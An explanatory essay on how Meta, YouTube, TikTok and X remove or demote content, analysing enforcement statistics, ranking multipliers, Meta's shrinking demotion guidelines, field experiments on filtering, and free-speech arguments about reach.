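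Meta narrowed its rules on hateful conduct by dropping a number of restrictions on what people may say about immigration and gender. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook anything they can say on television or in Congress. The change allowed some posts that used to break the rules, and any harm those posts did before presumably continues.

Meta also changed how it enforces the rules it kept. Its filters had scanned for every kind of violation, and Zuckerberg said they would now focus on illegal and high-severity ones. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require "much higher confidence" before taking content down. These changes leave up more posts that break the rules, although those posts are still prohibited.

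Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". He argued that the filters made too many mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. That is a serious argument, but deciding where to set the threshold also requires an estimate of how many harmful posts the change would leave up, and he gave none. Kaplan said that Meta had also begun using language models to double-check some enforcement decisions before acting on them. If the models are good enough, this could reduce mistaken removals while letting through fewer violations than the threshold change would.

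Meta's decision to end professional fact-checking in the United States probably had less effect on removal, though it got much of the attention. Meta says that elsewhere it uses fact-checkers to rate viral posts that it doesn't remove under its misinformation rules. In the United States it replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which appear only if users who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful.

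The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation, recommended that Meta study how its new hateful-conduct rules might harm LGBT people and people in poorer regions. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and a year later its *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) still listed the work as in progress. The board also wanted Meta to enforce its misinformation rule in crises without depending on signals from outside partners. In May 2026 Meta said it already did this, and declined to write a separate standard for AI-generated content.

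The other platforms made smaller changes:

- YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules, citing the "reduced burden of disease". Its general medical rule still applies to infectious diseases such as flu and measles.
- X merged its rules on spam, impersonation and manipulated media in 2025, without changing their wording according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*. In November 2025 it rewrote its civic rule, which now names elections, censuses and referendums explicitly, as Sifaoui (2025), in *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*, describes.
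- X also focused its automated enforcement in the UK on child protection in January 2026, according to Open Terms Archive, which tracks such documents.

### What enforcement figures leave out

Platforms publish impressive removal figures. *TikTok SA cracks down on harmful content* (Malinga, 2026) reports that TikTok took down 1.13 million videos in South Africa in the last quarter of 2025. The company found 99.9% of them before any user reported them and removed 98.4% within a day of posting. TikTok (2025) said that automation identified and took down over 85% of the content the company removed worldwide.

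All of these are percentages of what TikTok removed. If TikTok had left up another million South African videos that broke its rules, every figure would be the same. High percentages show that TikTok depends little on user reports, but they don't show how many violating videos it misses.

Prevalence is a better measure because it counts views of the rule-breaking content that enforcement missed. Meta's latest figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook is about 20 views in every 10,000. If another 1,500 of those 10,000 views went to permitted posts like the crime anecdote, the figure would not change. Each figure also covers only one rule, so fraud or harassment could be common even when the figure for violence is low.

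Outside researchers can count posts directly, but they have trouble establishing what caused a change. To study threats against members of Congress, the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at them before and after Meta's new policy. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that abuse as a whole tripled and threats rose to a little over four times their earlier number.

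The timing fits the group's explanation that Meta's retreat from proactive enforcement let more abuse through. But the group only compared comments before and after the policy change, and a new president took office the same month, so Americans may simply have become angrier with Congress. A similar count from a platform that kept its old enforcement would help separate the two explanations. Some of the comments counted as threats may also be casual violent talk, which Meta tries to distinguish from credible threats. If so, those comments never broke its rules.

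Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025 is also weaker than it looks. The company narrowed its hateful-conduct rule in the first week of that year, so almost the whole period falls after the change, and a steady rate can't show whether exposure jumped when the policy changed. The figure also wouldn't include posts that the old rule covered but the new one permits, however many people saw them.

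### Vaccine posts that stayed on Facebook

*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows in more detail how rule-breaking content can survive a determined effort to remove it. The researchers collected about a million posts from November 2019 to February 2022 from 488 public pages and groups, some opposed to vaccines and some in favour. They used the trend before Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation in late 2020 to forecast what would have happened without the policy, then compared the forecast with what did happen.

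Facebook removed a lot of content. Posts were an average of 51% below forecast on anti-vaccine pages and 63% below forecast in anti-vaccine groups. They were also 26% below forecast on pro-vaccine pages, which the researchers regard as an unintended effect of the policy.

Engagement held up much better than the number of posts. On anti-vaccine pages it was 37% below the forecast on average, but it repeatedly returned to the expected range. In anti-vaccine groups it was 52% above the forecast. Fewer posts were attracting more reactions each, so counting removals would have made the policy look far more effective than it was.

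The researchers attribute this partly to how Facebook connects its users. Anti-vaccine pages linked to one another, so people who lost one page could find another. After the policy, the share of posts with such links fell by 54% on average, but it had recovered by June 2021. Some groups also posted the same links almost simultaneously, which suggests that their administrators were coordinating.

Among the posts that remained, Broniatowski and colleagues found growth in several topics that Facebook's rules prohibited, including claims that vaccines cause autism and that they contain fetal tissue. They identified the topics with a topic model, a program that groups posts by the words they share. A topic about severe side effects and deaths from COVID-19 vaccines grew by 314% on anti-vaccine pages and 270% in groups, relative to the forecast.

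The 314% figure needs some care because the forecast behind it came from a period before the public had COVID-19 vaccines, so it could hardly have predicted many posts about their side effects. Over the whole study, the topic grew only 16% more on anti-vaccine pages than on pro-vaccine pages, which were following the same news. The difference was 88% during the months of the first rollout, when it probably mattered most.

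A topic model also can't show whether each post broke a rule. A truthful account of a bad reaction to a vaccine could end up in the same topic as a made-up story about a death. The evidence of failed enforcement is stronger for the autism claim, because Facebook had listed it among the false claims it would remove, which left moderators little to interpret.

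## How platforms reduce the reach of content they allow

A platform can leave a post up but show it to fewer people, so the post can lose most of its audience without being removed. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, argues that this is as much a form of content moderation as removal, although companies tend to present it as an improvement to their recommendations. For example, YouTube announced its policy on borderline videos in a blog post that also discussed viewers seeing too many cookie videos.

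### From a classifier's score to a smaller audience

In its simplest form, demotion has three steps. A classifier gives the post a violation score. The system turns this score into a multiplier between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the post's ranking score by that number:

**final score = E(v) × m(v)**

Here *v* is the violation score, E(v) is the ranking score the post would get from predicted engagement alone, and m(v) is the multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves the ranking score unchanged, and 0.5 halves it. The same formula can be used with a classifier that detects something no rule forbids, such as clickbait.

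Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50% to 90%, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Meta doesn't publish the sizes of its current cuts. When the company first published its list of demotions, the Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes* noted that the list didn't show how much reach a post would lose, or whether health misinformation lost more than spam.

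Meta names some of the signals it uses to rank posts, including whether a post probably contains nudity, graphic violence or another violation, whether fact-checkers have rated it false, and how many confirmed violations the account has. It keeps this part of its signal list short to make abuse harder.

Meta may also reduce a post's reach at more than one stage of ranking. It lists predictions about problematic content among the inputs to the final relevance score. Its June 2026 description of the feed also mentions "integrity processes" at an earlier stage, where a lightweight model narrows the posts to about 500. A demoted post that is dropped at that stage never gets a relevance score.

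Platforms can also bar a post from recommendations, which are posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes leaving out ineligible posts when the system gathers candidates, so they can't be recommended however much engagement they are predicted to get. The post's ranking for followers doesn't change. A page that gets 80% of its views from recommendations would lose those views, while a page that relies on followers might lose almost none.

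Facebook's *Recommendation Guidelines* (2020) listed the types of posts that the company allowed on its platforms but would not recommend. These included clickbait, engagement bait and giveaways, according to Social Media Today. Meta justifies the higher standard for recommendations in *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* on the grounds that users didn't choose to follow the accounts it recommends.

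### When demotion cancels the reward for nearing the line

In 2018, Zuckerberg argued for demotion on the grounds that posts get more engagement as they approach the limit of the rules, which gives writers a reason to approach it. Demotion removes this incentive only if a post's predicted engagement, times the multiplier that demotion applies to it, does not rise as the post gets closer to the limit. For example, if a riskier draft would get 25% more predicted engagement, its multiplier must be at least 20% lower.

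Suppose a page owner has three drafts of a story about a crime by an immigrant. The first reports it plainly, the second dwells on the culprit's nationality, and the third stops just short of attacking immigrants in general. The table uses invented figures and has two rows for the third draft, one for a mild reader response and one for a strong one.

| Draft | Violation score | Ranking score before demotion | Highest multiplier that removes the advantage |
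|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 100 | 1 |
| Dwells on nationality | 40% | 130 | 0.77 |
| Near the line, mild response | 80% | 180 | 0.56 |
| Near the line, strong response | 80% | 300 | 0.33 |

Suppose the platform halves the ranking score of any post with a violation score above 50%. This is enough if the response is mild, because the third draft falls from 180 to 90 and ranks below the plain draft. If the response is strong, the third draft falls from 300 to 150 and still beats the plain draft, so the platform would have to cut its score by two-thirds.

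Even in the mild case, the page owner does best with the second draft, which scores 130 and escapes the cut. A flat penalty above a threshold therefore encourages writers to aim just below it. The platform could avoid this by lowering the multiplier gradually, starting well before 40%. But if its classifier is accurate, six in ten posts that score 40% break no rule, so starting early would demote many permitted posts.

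Equal ranking scores don't fully remove the reward either. With a multiplier of 0.56, the third draft would reach about as many people as the plain one in the mild case, but it would still get 80% more reactions from them. A writer who earns money from views would gain nothing by choosing it, but one who wants comments would still gain a good deal.

Lowering a post's score also doesn't always lower its place in the feed. Nieman Lab (2021), drawing on the Washington Post's account of the leaked documents, reports that a few Facebook posts had scores as high as a billion. Cutting such a score in half still left the post at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Multiplying scores by a fraction is therefore least effective against the most engaging posts, where demotion matters most. Capping scores would help, as would barring demoted posts from recommendations.

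All of this concerns engagement that rises with the violation score. The allergy-drug headline would have a violation score near zero and a multiplier near 1, no matter how many worried readers shared it. To demote it, a platform needs a classifier that detects something other than rule-breaking.

### Meta's shrinking list of demotions

In September 2021, Facebook published its Content Distribution Guidelines, which list what it demotes. In *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*, Stepanov (2021) gave three reasons for demoting a post: users had said they disliked that kind of content, publishers needed an incentive to produce something better, or the content could be a problem for the community whatever its author intended.

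Meta started with 28 guidelines, counting back through its change log. It added one in December 2021 and has since removed or merged 25, which leaves four.

| Date | Guidelines that left the list | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | News articles without clear authorship | Demotion ended |
| June 2022 | Links to pages with sexual or shocking content | Demotion ended |
| September 2022 | Links to suspected cloaking sites, which show moderators a different page; low-quality browsing experiences | Demotion ended |
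| September 2022 | People who probably have several accounts | The Community Standards already cover this |
| December 2022 | Three overlapping guidelines on sharing, merged into one | Clarity |
| March 2023 | News publishers that people broadly distrust | No longer a ranking signal |
| October 2023 | Low-quality videos; pages posting unoriginal videos | Demotion ended |
| October 2023 | Content borderline to the Community Standards | Personalised ranking instead |
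| July 2025 | Comments likely to be reported or hidden | Personalised ranking instead |
| July 2025 | Thirteen others, including sensationalist health content, repeat violators and unsafe reporting about suicide | None |

Meta said it had stopped using the demotion or signal in only seven of the 25 cases in the log, which isn't enough to conclude that it has given up on demotion. For the thirteen guidelines it removed in July 2025 without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether the demotion ended, continued unannounced or became part of personalised ranking.

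One of the thirteen, the guideline on repeat violators, has probably survived in some form. Meta deleted it, but on a page with the same date as the deletion, Meta still says that a poster's past violations can affect how much reach a post loses. Meta also corrected the list in October 2024 because it still included a demotion of fake accounts that the company had not used since 2022. The list may therefore leave out demotions that Meta uses and include ones that it has stopped using.

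In late 2021, Meta began demoting more hostile speech that came close to breaking its rules. In June 2023, it stopped demoting borderline vaccine content and ended its worldwide demotion of COVID-19 content. It later revised its guideline on likely violations four times "to reflect our approach" to eating disorders and self-harm, scams, spam and terrorism. It is unclear from that wording whether Meta was demoting more or less of each.

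### The four guidelines that remain

The guidelines on engagement bait and clickbait are still in place. The other two guidelines cover fact-checked misinformation and probable violations of the Community Standards.

Meta still counts only explicit requests for engagement as engagement bait. Facebook also demotes whole Pages that rely on such requests. When Silverman and Huang announced this penalty, they said Facebook would phase it in over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt. Meta treats exchanging things for likes, shares or follows as spam, under a rule that allows removal. "I'll follow everyone who comments" could therefore be removed, while "comment if you love summer" only risks a demotion.

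The narrow definition leaves out a lot of content that people would call engagement bait, because a post can attract reactions without asking for them. Engadget's *Meta finally acknowledges that Facebook has a major spam problem* criticized Meta for not mentioning, in its action against spam, "AI slop", the bizarre generated images, such as "Shrimp Jesus", that people post to collect reactions.

Meta's *Clickbait Links* covers posts that mislead readers about what a link leads to. These posts typically withhold information, use phrases such as "You won't believe..." or contain many exclamation marks. The test is whether the post matches the linked article, so the guideline does not cover a post that accurately describes a misleading article.

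Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that Meta's systems flag as likely violations but that nobody has confirmed. These include posts flagged for hate speech, incitement, bullying, scams and graphic violence. Meta removes a post if it confirms the violation. Since Meta now requires more confidence before removing a post, more posts presumably stay in this category.

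This guideline also limits the effect of the October 2023 change. Borderline posts resemble violations, so a classifier for violations can give them high scores. The third draft of the crime story, which scored 80%, could lose reach under this guideline although it breaks no rule. Meta no longer has a general guideline that demotes borderline posts for everyone, but it probably still demotes some of them for everyone by mistake.

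### Personalised demotion and the people it spares

The multiplier in personalised demotion depends on the reader as well as the post. Meta says it makes borderline content "less visible for those who prefer not to see it".

Facebook infers these preferences partly from behaviour. Its systems predict whether a user will hide a post, report it or react to it with the angry emoji, and each of these predictions reduces the post's distribution to that user. The treatment of angry reactions reverses an earlier policy of giving the angry emoji and other reactions five times the weight of a like. But Meta still uses predicted comments, among other predictions, to judge a post's value. So a user who reacts to crime stories with the angry emoji may see fewer of them, but may see more if they write angry comments.

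Users can also choose "Show less" on a post, which temporarily lowers the scores of similar posts, or "Show more", which raises them. A separate control lets users adjust how strongly Facebook demotes low-quality and sensitive content for them, so someone who enjoys clickbait can reduce the demotion. Techlicious reports that many people don't know this control exists.

Demoting a post only for people likely to dislike it is a reasonable way to protect them, but it does much less to reduce the writer's incentive to post it. Suppose a page has 1,000 followers who would all see a provocative post. Of these, 200 are enthusiasts with a 10% chance of reacting, and the other 800 have a 1% chance. Without demotion, the post gets about 28 reactions. If Facebook halves its reach for everyone, it gets 14. If Facebook halves its reach only among the 800, the post loses 40% of its views but still gets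 24 reactions, because the people who no longer see it were unlikely to react.

The post may also affect the enthusiasts most. A user who argues under every story about immigrant crime rarely hides one, so the system has little evidence that he would rather not see them. If Zuckerberg was right that people engage with borderline posts even when they dislike them, engagement is a poor measure of what people want to see. Meta also uses surveys about which posts were worth a user's time. These may correct some of the error, but how much depends on weights that Meta doesn't publish.

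Meta has moved towards personalising political content as well. Its *Our Approach to Political Content* explains that the company will treat political posts more like other content and may recommend them from accounts a user doesn't follow. A political post can therefore again reach people who don't follow the account if the system predicts that they want it.

### Fact-checks, labels and notes

Outside the United States, how much Meta demotes some posts depends on how independent fact-checkers rate them. Meta's *How fact-checking works* says that the company "dramatically" reduces the distribution of posts rated False or Altered, and makes a smaller reduction for posts rated Partly False. Meta may also temporarily demote a post before anyone has checked it if its systems predict misinformation, based partly on comments that express disbelief.

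The rating most relevant to misleading posts made of true statements is Missing Context. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* says that Meta generally labels posts with this rating without limiting their distribution, but that is only true of the ordinary feed. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, these posts are also excluded from recommendations and can't appear in adverts. A page's followers would see such a post as usual, with a notice attached, but strangers would be much less likely to see it.

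The programme is small by design. Fact-checkers prioritise provably false claims that are spreading or important, and they don't rate opinions or politicians' statements. Meta applies a rating automatically only to identical or nearly identical copies, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. As a result, a writer can often escape a rating by rewriting the post.

When accounts repeatedly share posts rated False or Altered, Meta ranks everything they post lower for 90 days, and their Pages can't earn money or advertise. Meta stopped demoting fact-checked posts in the United States when it ended professional fact-checking there, a change it had announced in January 2025. It may still demote certain hoaxes, such as commercial ones, but sharing a fact-checked post no longer counts as a strike against an American account. A Community Note may now correct such a post instead.

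Twitter used to demote posts that it labelled. Gillespie quotes its 2020 policy on vaccine misinformation, which reduced the visibility of labelled tweets for everyone except the account's followers. X says its Community Notes do not reduce a post's visibility.

### YouTube and TikTok

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that "could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were phoney miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as the attacks of September 11. The second category includes some permitted videos that are not borderline, such as flat-earth videos, which are not close to breaking any rule on violence or hate.

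YouTube said that its change to recommendations would affect less than 1% of the content on the platform. The affected videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. The company began with a small set of videos in the United States and extended the policy to every market by March 2021.

To demote borderline videos, YouTube says it has outside evaluators make several assessments of a video's quality, trains machine-learning models on the consensus, and applies the models to videos at scale. Business Today (2021) quotes Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, as saying that the system "classifies, filters and demotes" borderline videos. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* shows that the company still uses outside evaluators, who follow Google's public guidelines for judging search results and work separately from the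 staff who enforce the removal rules. YouTube can therefore demote a misleading video even if its violation score is close to zero.

In a later statement, YouTube set a goal of keeping "views of non-subscribed, recommended borderline content below 0.5%". It didn't specify what this is a percentage of, though Goodrow's remarks suggest all views on the site. Outsiders can't independently check the figure because YouTube defines the category, trains the classifier and counts the views.

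TikTok allows some videos but makes them ineligible for its For You feed of recommended videos. These include videos that present evidence selectively, make demeaning insinuations or show minor stunts. In 2022 Gillespie quoted guidelines under which TikTok might also limit the reach of spam, shocking videos and videos still under review, either in the feed or by redirecting searches.

A TikTok video is either eligible for recommendation or not, so even extremely high engagement can't outweigh ineligibility, whereas a post with a score of a billion points outweighed Facebook's multipliers. Ineligibility is probably also a heavier penalty than exclusion from Facebook's recommendations, because TikTok depends more on recommendations and less on posts from friends. But a video that narrowly avoids the rule keeps its full reach, so creators have a reason to stop just short of it, as they do with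 any other threshold.

### X's reach limits and loss of revenue

X reserves a restrictive label for critical civic cases. Its code can also stop counting predicted replies for posts that solicit replies, though that part of the code may not be live.

Removing one term can lower a score much more than halving the total. In the earlier example with X's weights, the crime anecdote scored 0.244, and predicted replies added 0.300 to that score. Halving the score would give 0.122, only just below the library photos at 0.127. Removing the replies term would give −0.056. But the anecdote may well not be labeled, because it contains no request.

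In July 2026 X also introduced a financial penalty for engagement bait. It shares revenue with some users who attract large audiences, and *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that accounts will lose their place in the revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement three or more times. X will also refer them to its policy team for suspension. Nikita Bier, then head of product, gave "I'll follow everyone who replies" as an example and said that Grok, X's AI system, had become better at finding such posts. The same update redirects earnings from copied posts to the original author. Bier said X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in that payment cycle.

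An account that loses its payments can still reach the same number of people unless X suspends it, and someone who posts for political reasons may never have wanted the money. The rule applies to direct requests, so a creator who earns a living from true but infuriating stories would still get paid.

YouTube withholds money more broadly, limiting or removing adverts on videos that advertisers would consider controversial, even if the videos break no removal rule. The criteria can be extremely detailed. In February 2026, YouTube decided that videos showing 30-round gun magazines could earn advertising revenue, raising the previous limit of 29 rounds. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) reports that YouTube has also clarified which videos qualify for payment, to discourage low-quality AI content. Such rules make videos less profitable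 but don't stop anyone from seeing them.

### Which sample posts these measures would catch

The table applies these measures to the five sample posts, again as an interpretation of the published rules.

| Post | Measures that could reduce its reach | Where it would probably keep its reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Comment YES if you agree" | Meta's engagement bait guideline, unless the opinion concerns a public issue; X's reply-fishing label, if live | YouTube's borderline policy doesn't address it |
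| True anecdote about a crime by an immigrant | Facebook's personalised ranking, for users likely to hide or report it; TikTok's rule on insinuations | X, and Facebook users who like to argue with such posts |
| Headline about the teacher and the allergy drug | YouTube's policy on harmful misinformation; TikTok's rule on selective evidence; a Missing Context rating on Meta outside the US | X, and Facebook in the US |
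| Quetta death toll of 80 instead of "at least 78" | A Partly False rating on Meta outside the US, in theory | Nearly everywhere |
| Video glamorising a ride on a train roof | TikTok's For You rule, but only for a milder stunt, since it removes this one | X lists no rule on stunts, and none of Meta's four guidelines names them |

The allergy-drug headline is the hardest to classify. Meta's clickbait guideline mentions withholding information, and the headline withholds the fact that nothing links the drug to the death. If the article reveals the lack of a link in its sixth paragraph, a moderator could reasonably call the headline clickbait. If the article never mentions it, the headline matches the article and the guideline doesn't apply, although the reader is worse off for never learning it. Before July 2025, Meta's guideline on sensationalist health content might have been another reason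 to demote the post.

Meta's classifier can easily recognise a request such as "Comment YES if you agree", but whether the exception for showing support applies depends on what the opinion is about. A page that asks for a YES to lower taxes may keep its reach, while one that asks for a YES to pineapple on pizza may lose it. The exception then protects the post that is more likely to start an argument.

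## What reducing reach achieves and the objections to it

Platforms demote posts so that fewer people see them. Zuckerberg has argued that demotion also gives people less reason to write them. Field experiments show that filters can sharply reduce how often people see offensive posts, but there is much less evidence that filters change what people write.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, who join with their real names and home addresses. Each trial had 100,000 users, half of whom had a filter that hid offensive content. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, while Grüning and Katsaros controlled the analysis.

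The 2022 trial covered comments shown to American members. The filter hid a comment only if a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model also predicted that community moderators would probably vote to remove it. Over 30 days, the filtered group viewed 12% fewer offensive comments than the control group. The reduction was probably so small because the filter could hide a comment only after a member reported it, and by then many people had already read it.

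The 2023 trial ran in four English-speaking countries and didn't depend on reports. Perspective, a Google classifier, gave each post and comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1 almost as soon as a member wrote it, and the filter hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. It also held back notifications that led to hidden posts. Over 60 days, views of offensive posts were 95% lower than in the control group, and views of offensive comments were about 70% lower.

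Neither filter detectably changed how often people visited, how much they read or posted, or how many adverts they saw. Users with a filter also wrote about as much offensive content as before. Of the 24 measures of behaviour across the two trials, only the average toxicity of the comments people viewed changed, falling by 4.8% with the 2023 filter and by 2.6% without it.

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering hides content without changing behaviour. They suspect this is because the platform never tells authors what it has done.

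### How much the null results show

These null results are much more informative about visits than about offensive comments. Calculations from the published statistics rule out a fall of more than about 3% in visits during the 2023 trial, which should reassure platforms that fear losing users. The margin of error for the number of offensive comments people wrote is roughly 40% either way, because so few people wrote any, so the trial could easily have missed a fall of a quarter.

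Grüning and Katsaros also ran Bayesian tests, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none. These mostly favoured no effect, but they add very little because they used random samples of only 1,000 users. One test favoured no effect on views of offensive comments by about ten to one, although the full trial had found a 70% fall.

The trials also can't show whether people write fewer offensive posts when those posts lose readers. The filter changed what people in the test group saw, but not who saw their posts. Both groups wrote for the same mix of filtered and unfiltered neighbours, so an offensive post lost about the same share of its audience whichever group its author was in.

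The 95% figure also needs care, because the same classifier selected the posts to hide and counted the offensive posts people saw. For example, an insulting post that scored 0.65 stayed up and didn't count as offensive. Members with the filter reported the posts they saw about as often as before, so they may not have found their feeds much more pleasant, though such reports are rare.

### Why a browser extension had a larger effect

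Hiding toxic posts lowered engagement in the browser-extension experiment by Stalinski and his co-authors, but not on Nextdoor. The most likely explanation is that the extension hid far more.

| | Browser extension | Nextdoor, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 742 heavy desktop users, mostly recruited through Twitter adverts | 100,000 members, many of them rarely active |
| Toxicity score that triggered hiding | Above 0.3 | 0.70 or more |
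| Share of content hidden | About 7% | About 0.1% |
| Change in use | 9% less time on Facebook | None detected |

Nextdoor had very little offensive content to hide. In the control group, about 6 in every 10,000 posts viewed and about 24 in every 10,000 comments were offensive. Among 40,000 participants the researchers studied more closely, only 7% had seen any offensive content in the month before the trial, and about 69% hadn't visited the site at all that month.

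If engagement falls in proportion to the amount hidden, the Facebook result implies a drop of only about 0.13% on Nextdoor. That is too small for the trial there to have detected, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. The kind of platform may also matter, since people might behave differently when arguing with a neighbour than with a stranger, but neither experiment can separate this from the effect of the amount hidden.

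Kalra (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, replacing the usual ranking with random posts for some of them. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and usage by 35%. But the random feed also removed the ranker's other choices for each user, so most of the drop in usage probably had little to do with toxicity. Users with the random feed also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, so sharing of toxic posts fell by less than exposure did.

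### Hiding a comment and deleting it

A study of Facebook comes closer to testing the writer's incentive, because it follows people whose own comments were hidden or deleted. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West analysed 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment by how likely it was to break Facebook's rule on violence and incitement. Above a certain score, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who kept the default settings. Above a higher score, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter.

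A comment just above one of these thresholds is very similar to a comment just below it, but Facebook treats them differently. The researchers could compare the two to estimate the effect of each penalty almost as if Facebook had imposed it at random.

First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion cut this by 0.12, or about half, and also cut their commenting by about a third that week. Commenting recovered within a month, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted.

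Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author or on the rest of the thread. This null result is more convincing than Nextdoor's on offensive writing because the sample included over 700,000 first-time offenders. That is enough to rule out a drop of more than about 0.01 in the number of further comments hidden or deleted per person in the first week.

Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains the difference. This is plausible, since people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. But Facebook warned people only when it deleted their comments, not when it hid them, so the study can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of deletion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that hiding might work better at a different threshold.

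In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people, although Facebook hadn't told them about the deletion. Perhaps the author stopped provoking them after being warned.

A Twitter experiment by the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán gives some reason to doubt that moderation deters people. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), reporting hateful posts didn't affect how active the people who wrote them were or how likely they were to post hate again. But reports don't always lead to removal, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence about removal itself.

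None of these studies looked separately at people who write for reach. Someone who leaves an angry comment may never check how many people read it, but a page owner who earns money from views probably checks every day and could notice a drop without being told. Zuckerberg's argument is most plausible for page owners like this.

### What YouTube's own figure measures

In late 2019, YouTube said that watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by an average of 70% in the United States. This figure covered only watch time from recommendations to people who didn't subscribe to the channel. If a video got 60% of its watch time this way, a 70% fall would reduce its total watch time by 42%.

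Gillespie cites a critic who pointed out that outsiders can hardly confirm this figure either. If YouTube's classifier missed a misleading video, the video kept its audience and wasn't counted in the figure. Nextdoor's 95% figure has the same weakness, but its trial at least compared users with a randomly chosen control group. YouTube's figure is also seven years old, so it is poor evidence of what the company recommends now.

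Facebook's early evidence was even weaker. Gillespie says the graphs in Zuckerberg's 2018 note "look mathematical, but are not". Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, had much better data, but they measured what people did after Facebook hid a comment, not how many readers the comment lost.

### Whether reach is part of free speech

Some people see no free-speech problem in demotion because a right to speak is not a right to an audience. As the researcher Renée DiResta put it, "free speech is not free reach". The Council of Europe notes that platforms also have rights, including freedom of enterprise. Platforms' terms can also allow them to demote posts.

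Jeff Howard, a political philosopher at University College London, thinks demotion still needs a justification. In *Remove or Reduce?*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, he imagines a law that forces platforms to demote everything that promotes Catholicism or supports the Labour Party. Many people would call this an attack on free speech, even though every post would stay up. Howard accepts that governments are more dangerous than companies because they can arrest people. But he argues that the largest platforms have so much influence over public debate that they can't justify demotion simply by saying they are private businesses.

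Howard and his colleague Beatriz Kira propose five tests from international human-rights law. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, follow clear rules published in advance, be capable of achieving the aim, go no further than necessary, and do enough good to justify any harm it causes. Demotion can pass these tests when removal fails. If the aim is to stop falsehoods from dominating a debate about climate change, for example, a platform only has to make them rarer, so deleting them goes further than necessary. Howard applies the same reasoning to videos that promote aggressive fasting, which he thinks do most of their damage when a vulnerable person sees a stream of them.

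The argument works best for harm that builds up over many posts. The anecdote about a crime by an immigrant, for example, probably does little harm unless a reader sees many like it. The argument is weaker for the allergy-drug headline, because a reader might stop taking a medicine after seeing the headline once. Demotion would reduce the number of people who saw it, but it would be just as misleading to those who did.

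Howard argues that demotion achieves its aim by definition, because the aim is to make the content less visible. This is too quick, because lower visibility is only useful if it leads to something else, such as better-informed debate or fewer eating disorders, and it may not. The Nextdoor trials don't show whether it does, because they didn't measure attitudes or well-being. Howard does acknowledge that his examples rest on guesses about harm that social scientists need to test.

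Demotion can also be so severe that it amounts to removal. Emily McTernan, the podcast's host, compares extreme demotion to a government that lets an author publish a book but keeps the few copies in a bunker. Howard agrees that demotion gets closer to removal as it becomes more severe. Moving a post a few places down therefore needs much less justification than keeping it out of every recommendation and search result.

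### Vague rules and hidden mistakes

"Borderline content" is too loose a category to easily meet the requirement for clear rules. Gillespie observes that demotion lets platforms act against posts they "know" are bad, even when they can't easily explain why. This flexibility helps against a conspiracy theory that keeps changing, but it leaves writers with no clear rule to follow, because the platform can't state one.

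Howard says platforms have become much more open about what they demote. Meta's shrinking list of demotions is less encouraging. Published rules can also be questionable. YouTube says it recommends flat-earth videos less, for example, but Howard considers such content "pretty innocuous" and isn't sure platforms should demote it.

Classifiers will make mistakes even if the rules are clear. A mistaken demotion usually harms the author less than a mistaken removal, which is a good reason to prefer demotion when the platform is unsure. But the author is also less likely to notice a demotion, and so less likely to appeal.

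Gillespie also worries that demotion falls unequally on different groups. Sex workers who suspect that a platform is hiding their posts, for example, have had to gather evidence themselves. Without data from the platforms, it is hard to tell how often these suspicions are right.

### The hospital video

Demotion can also keep important news from people. In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of injured and lifeless children on the ground after an apparent strike at or near Gaza's Al-Shifa Hospital. After the Hamas attacks of October 7, Meta had lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove graphic content from the region. Its systems removed the video and automatically rejected the user's appeal.

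Meta restored a video from Gaza after the Oversight Board selected the case, but put it behind a warning screen, limited it to adults and barred it from recommendations. The board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 approved of the warning screen but held that excluding the video from recommendations was neither necessary nor proportionate for content that raised awareness of possible human-rights abuses. The board also noted that journalists had limited access to Gaza, which made posts by ordinary people more important.

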